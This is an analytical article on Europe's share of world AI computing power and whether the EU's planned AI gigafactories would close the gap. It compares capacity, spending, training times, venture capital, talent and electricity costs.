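Epoch AI traced chips through customs records and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, assumes a share of roughly 5% for Europe, down from 6–7% in early 2025. That figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's share must be lower.

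Another estimate gives much the same result. *AI power play*, an article for Euronews by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, says the United States has 17 times Europe's AI supercomputing capacity and 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power. Together, these figures give Europe a little over 4% of the world total.

China's share is harder to estimate. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11% by electrical power but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The 5% figure looks too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or nearly 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the world.

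The gap was much narrower in December 2020. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) attributes about 11% of the capacity it counted that month to the EU, 41% to the United States and 36% to China. The Federal Reserve may have counted different facilities from Epoch AI, but the change since then is too large for that to be the only explanation.

Stanford HAI's world total makes it possible to work out what the gigafactories would do if they opened at full scale today:

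| | Now | With 600,000 more in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (5%) | 855,000 | 1.46 million |
| China (10%) | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| United States (72%) | 12.3 million | 12.3 million |
| US capacity as a multiple of Europe's | 14 | 8.5 |

The seven gigafactories would increase Europe's computing power by 70%, to almost as much as China's. But Europe 2031 estimates that the world's capacity, measured in electrical power, is growing about 2.2-fold a year. After three years at that rate, the United States would have around 130 million H100-equivalents, and the seven gigafactories would equal less than half a percent of that.

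Private projects will affect Europe's share much more than the gigafactories will. Europe 2031 expects Europe's AI data centres to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, based on sites that companies and governments have announced. The gigafactories' 930 MW would be about 4% of the 2031 figure. Even with this growth, Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to about 5%, because other regions are building too. The rise to 8% may be optimistic. If the world's capacity grows 2.2-fold during 2026, from 30 GW at the start, Europe's 2 GW will be only about 3% of the total at the end of the year.

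### What the companies are spending

Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan to invest $650 billion in data centres in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in DW's *AI* (2026). The €30 billion gigafactory venture is worth about $34 billion at the exchange rate in the Associated Press story on the tender, which equals about 19 days of that spending. The EU's €5 billion would cover about three days, and the €1 billion it can actually commit would cover about 15 hours.

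Chinese companies have less AI revenue to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But they still build on a scale the EU would struggle to match with its own money. The Horinger site alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than the $5.7 billion the EU might spend on all seven gigafactories. Its capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents is slightly above the minimum for a medium-scale gigafactory.

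### Training a model on 100,000 H100s

A developer does not need a million chips to train one good model, so Europe could fall far behind in total capacity and still be able to train advanced models. The length of a training run depends on four numbers:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The Bertelsmann Stiftung study gives a maximum four times as high, which the chip reaches only with shorter numbers. If a run achieves 40% of the 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

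| Machine | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| Large project, full-scale minimum (100,000) | 29 days |
| Medium-scale project, full-scale minimum (75,000) | 39 days |
| Large project, Phase 1 minimum (40,000) | 72 days |
| Medium-scale project, Phase 1 minimum (25,000) | 116 days |

These times assume actual H100s. With B200s, the first run would take about 40 days in 16-bit formats.

A model trained with 10^26 operations would be far larger than most of Europe's. By October 2025 developers had trained 36 models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that number. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung study, American laboratories trained 28 of these models, Chinese laboratories six and Mistral two. Even the smallest permitted Phase 1 centre could complete a 10^25-operation run in 12 days, so the first phase could help a European developer without money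 from the next EU budget.

Some of the best American models also need less computing than many people had assumed. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which a model improves through trial and feedback. A large gigafactory could therefore train most current Claude models in under a month.

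That would not be enough to produce a model as good as Claude. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, because the company's claim covers only "most" of its models. The developer would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A European laboratory with weaker methods might use 10^26 operations and get a worse model.

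The calculation also covers only the training of the finished model. A company needs chips before that, to run many experiments to find out which data and methods work, and afterwards, to answer customers' requests. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Based on Stanford HAI's world total, that would be an average of more than a million H100-equivalents per company, or over ten large gigafactories of the minimum size.

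A gigafactory will not reserve all its chips for one developer either. In the earlier example of a large Phase 1 project, public buyers got 40 million H100-equivalent hours a year at €2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million of these hours, so it would take about 21 months even if it used all the public hours. The developer could rent the rest of the machine instead, but at the same price the whole run would cost about €139 million.

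Mistral could afford that, but most European start-ups could not. They raise about $8.5 million in their first funding round, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz. If a start-up spent all of it on computing time, it could buy about 5% of the run. Some small firms will be able to use the public hours for free, which would help them with fine-tuning and small models much more than it would help them compete with Anthropic.

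### The case for computing power as the bottleneck

Supporters of the plan believe that European companies would do more with AI if they had more chips. In its June report to the European Parliament, quoted by ABC News, the Commission described European providers as "struggling to work at the frontier" while their customers relied on American ones. Computing power is also scarce worldwide. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, European firms without their own chips have to compete with much richer buyers for computing power.

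Europe 2031 also makes a political argument. Chipmakers are already producing nearly as much as they can, so any chips Europe gets are unavailable to other regions. A continent with a meaningful share of the world's computing power would also be harder to threaten, because foreign governments would hesitate to cut off its access to AI. The argument is sensible, but the gigafactories are too small to provide much of this protection. Their 930 MW would be about 0.25% of the 373 GW that Europe 2031 expects the world to have in 2031.

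China's experience suggests that building capable AI models depends on more than computing power. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung study, strong researchers and more efficient training methods have enabled Chinese developers to build very capable models despite American limits on their chip supply. Europe can get chips more easily. Its companies can legally buy the processors that Chinese buyers have to smuggle, and the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China exceed the minimum for all seven gigafactories. European companies could have ordered as many, and the fact that most did not suggests that they lacked money or customers rather than access.

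Supporters would reply that public orders solve precisely this problem, by giving investors a first customer. But some investors have planned large European centres without one. The Bertelsmann Stiftung study listed these sites in the EU in October 2025:

| Site | Developer | Planned H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Nebius | 60,000 | 2025 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Fluidstack, for Mistral | 500,000 | 2026 |
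| Valence, France | Sesterce | 40,000 | 2026 |
| Southern France | Sesterce | 200,000 | 2027 |
| Grand Est, France (two sites) | Sesterce | 250,000 each | 2028 |

Together they would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents by 2028, more than twice the gigafactories' minimum. The Mistral campus alone would be nearly as large as all seven gigafactories combined, and Fluidstack wanted to expand it to 1 GW by 2028. Mistral already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres in Paris, according to ABC News. But according to the study, many projects of this kind were only announcements, so the companies may not have paid for the chips.

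If developers build most of these sites on time, Europe can get large AI centres without public orders, and the gigafactories will mainly add services for public bodies and small firms. If the projects stall for lack of finance, the case for the EU's approach will be much stronger.

### The case that the plan is too small and too slow

Critics who agree that Europe needs more computing power often want a far bigger programme. In the more hopeful scenario in Europe 2031, the continent aims for 15% of the world's capacity by 2031, three times its current share. That would be about 56 GW, or 60 times the load of the seven gigafactories.

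The EU hopes to triple its total data centre capacity, not just its capacity for AI, within five to seven years, Shelton reported. That means growth of 17–25% a year. If Europe's AI capacity grew only that fast, its share of the world total would shrink every year, because the world's AI capacity is more than doubling annually.

To reach the 15% goal, Europe would need about 35 GW more than the 21 GW that Europe 2031 already expects. Foxconn expects a Vera Rubin data centre to cost $47 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the extra capacity would cost more than $1.6 trillion. European governments could not pay for it. Europe 2031 expects American AI companies to make some of the investment, which would ease the shortage of computing power but leave Europe dependent on those companies.

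The complaint that the EU is too slow is more practical, because the EU could fix this without spending trillions. A consortium can make up for some of the delay with newer chips and a larger centre, but it cannot recover the customers who signed contracts elsewhere in the meantime.

### The case that Europe's shortage lies elsewhere

**Demand.** The Bertelsmann Stiftung study doubted that each gigafactory could find one very large customer, and it counted Mistral as Europe's only leading AI laboratory. Gigafactories would otherwise need smaller customers, who can also rent chips from "neoclouds", specialist companies that are often cheaper. Some leading neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers who want to avoid American providers already have an alternative.

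The study's concern about demand for frontier training is reasonable, but demand for inference may be less of a problem because it is growing fast and does not depend on where developers train their models. Commercial users also have some needs that the AI Factories cannot meet, or cannot meet quickly enough, according to the study. However, heavy use of the AI Factories would be weak evidence of demand for gigafactories, since start-ups and small firms get free support there. The better test is whether customers sign contracts at a price that covers a consortium's costs.

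**Venture capital.** Clark Parsons, who leads the European Startup Network, told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that if he had to name one hurdle for European AI companies, it would be finance. American investors put $60–70 billion a year into AI start-ups, compared with $7–8 billion in the EU, and American venture funds manage about six times as much money as European ones. Lovable, a fast-growing AI company in Stockholm with Swedish founders and early investors, is registered in Delaware because that makes American capital easier to raise.

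The ratio of nearly nine to one may be out of date. With Warso's figure of $17.5 billion for 2025, it falls to less than four to one, although that figure seems to cover more countries than the EU. Money is a serious constraint on either count, and start-ups need it for more than computing time. Free hours at a gigafactory would save a young company some cash, but they would not cover its engineers' salaries or help it sell in 27 national markets. According to Batista Cabanas and Heinz, closing a sale there takes 30% longer than in the United States, and the average deal is half the size.

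The French economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation and growth, told DW that Europe should start with a better research environment and more long-term funding. He also wants more venture capital and pension funds. For research with military uses, he proposes a French-German agency that other countries could join, modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that helped to create the internet.

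Aghion also wants Europe to use its excellent health data to develop specialised AI for medicine, since it may never catch up in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Thomas Saueressig of the German software company SAP makes a similar case for manufacturing. Specialised models usually need much less computing power than general ones, which weakens the argument for putting 100,000 chips on one site. The tender's managed services suit this strategy better, since a hospital group could use them to fine-tune an existing model on its own data.

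The EU also loses AI talent to the United States. It has about 30% more AI professionals per person, Batista Cabanas and Heinz report, but three-quarters of European AI doctoral students at American universities stay in the country for at least five years. Some presumably stay because American laboratories have more chips, in which case gigafactories could persuade a few to return. Higher pay and better-funded employers would still be reasons to stay.

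Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to the Commission report quoted by ABC News. Higher prices have only a modest effect on the total cost of a centre, even one that uses as much electricity as a city, because the chips are so expensive.

A Vera Rubin rack needs about 0.54 kW per H100-equivalent, or 0.59 kW with 10% extra for cooling and other equipment. This comparison assumes that electricity costs €50 per megawatt-hour in the United States and three times as much in Europe. The rack costs about €15,300 per H100-equivalent, or €0.35 an hour if it runs continuously for five years.

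| Cost per H100-equivalent hour | At €50 per MWh | At €150 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | €0.35 | €0.35 |
| Electricity | €0.03 | €0.09 |
| Total | €0.38 | €0.44 |

Tripling the electricity price raises the total by about 16%, and by less once buildings, staff and interest are included. A neocloud competing on price or a customer with a large training run would still care about that difference, but a hospital that wants its data to stay under European law would probably pay it.

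The disadvantage also varies within Europe. Europe 2031 expects large AI centres to concentrate where fossil-free power is steadily available, and names Nordic hydropower, French nuclear and Iberian solar as likely sources. Finland, France, Spain and Portugal are among the prospective gigafactory hosts. Germany, which may have two bidders, could offer old industrial sites with gigawatt-scale grid connections. An existing connection may matter more than cheap electricity to a consortium that has 18 months to open its gigafactory.
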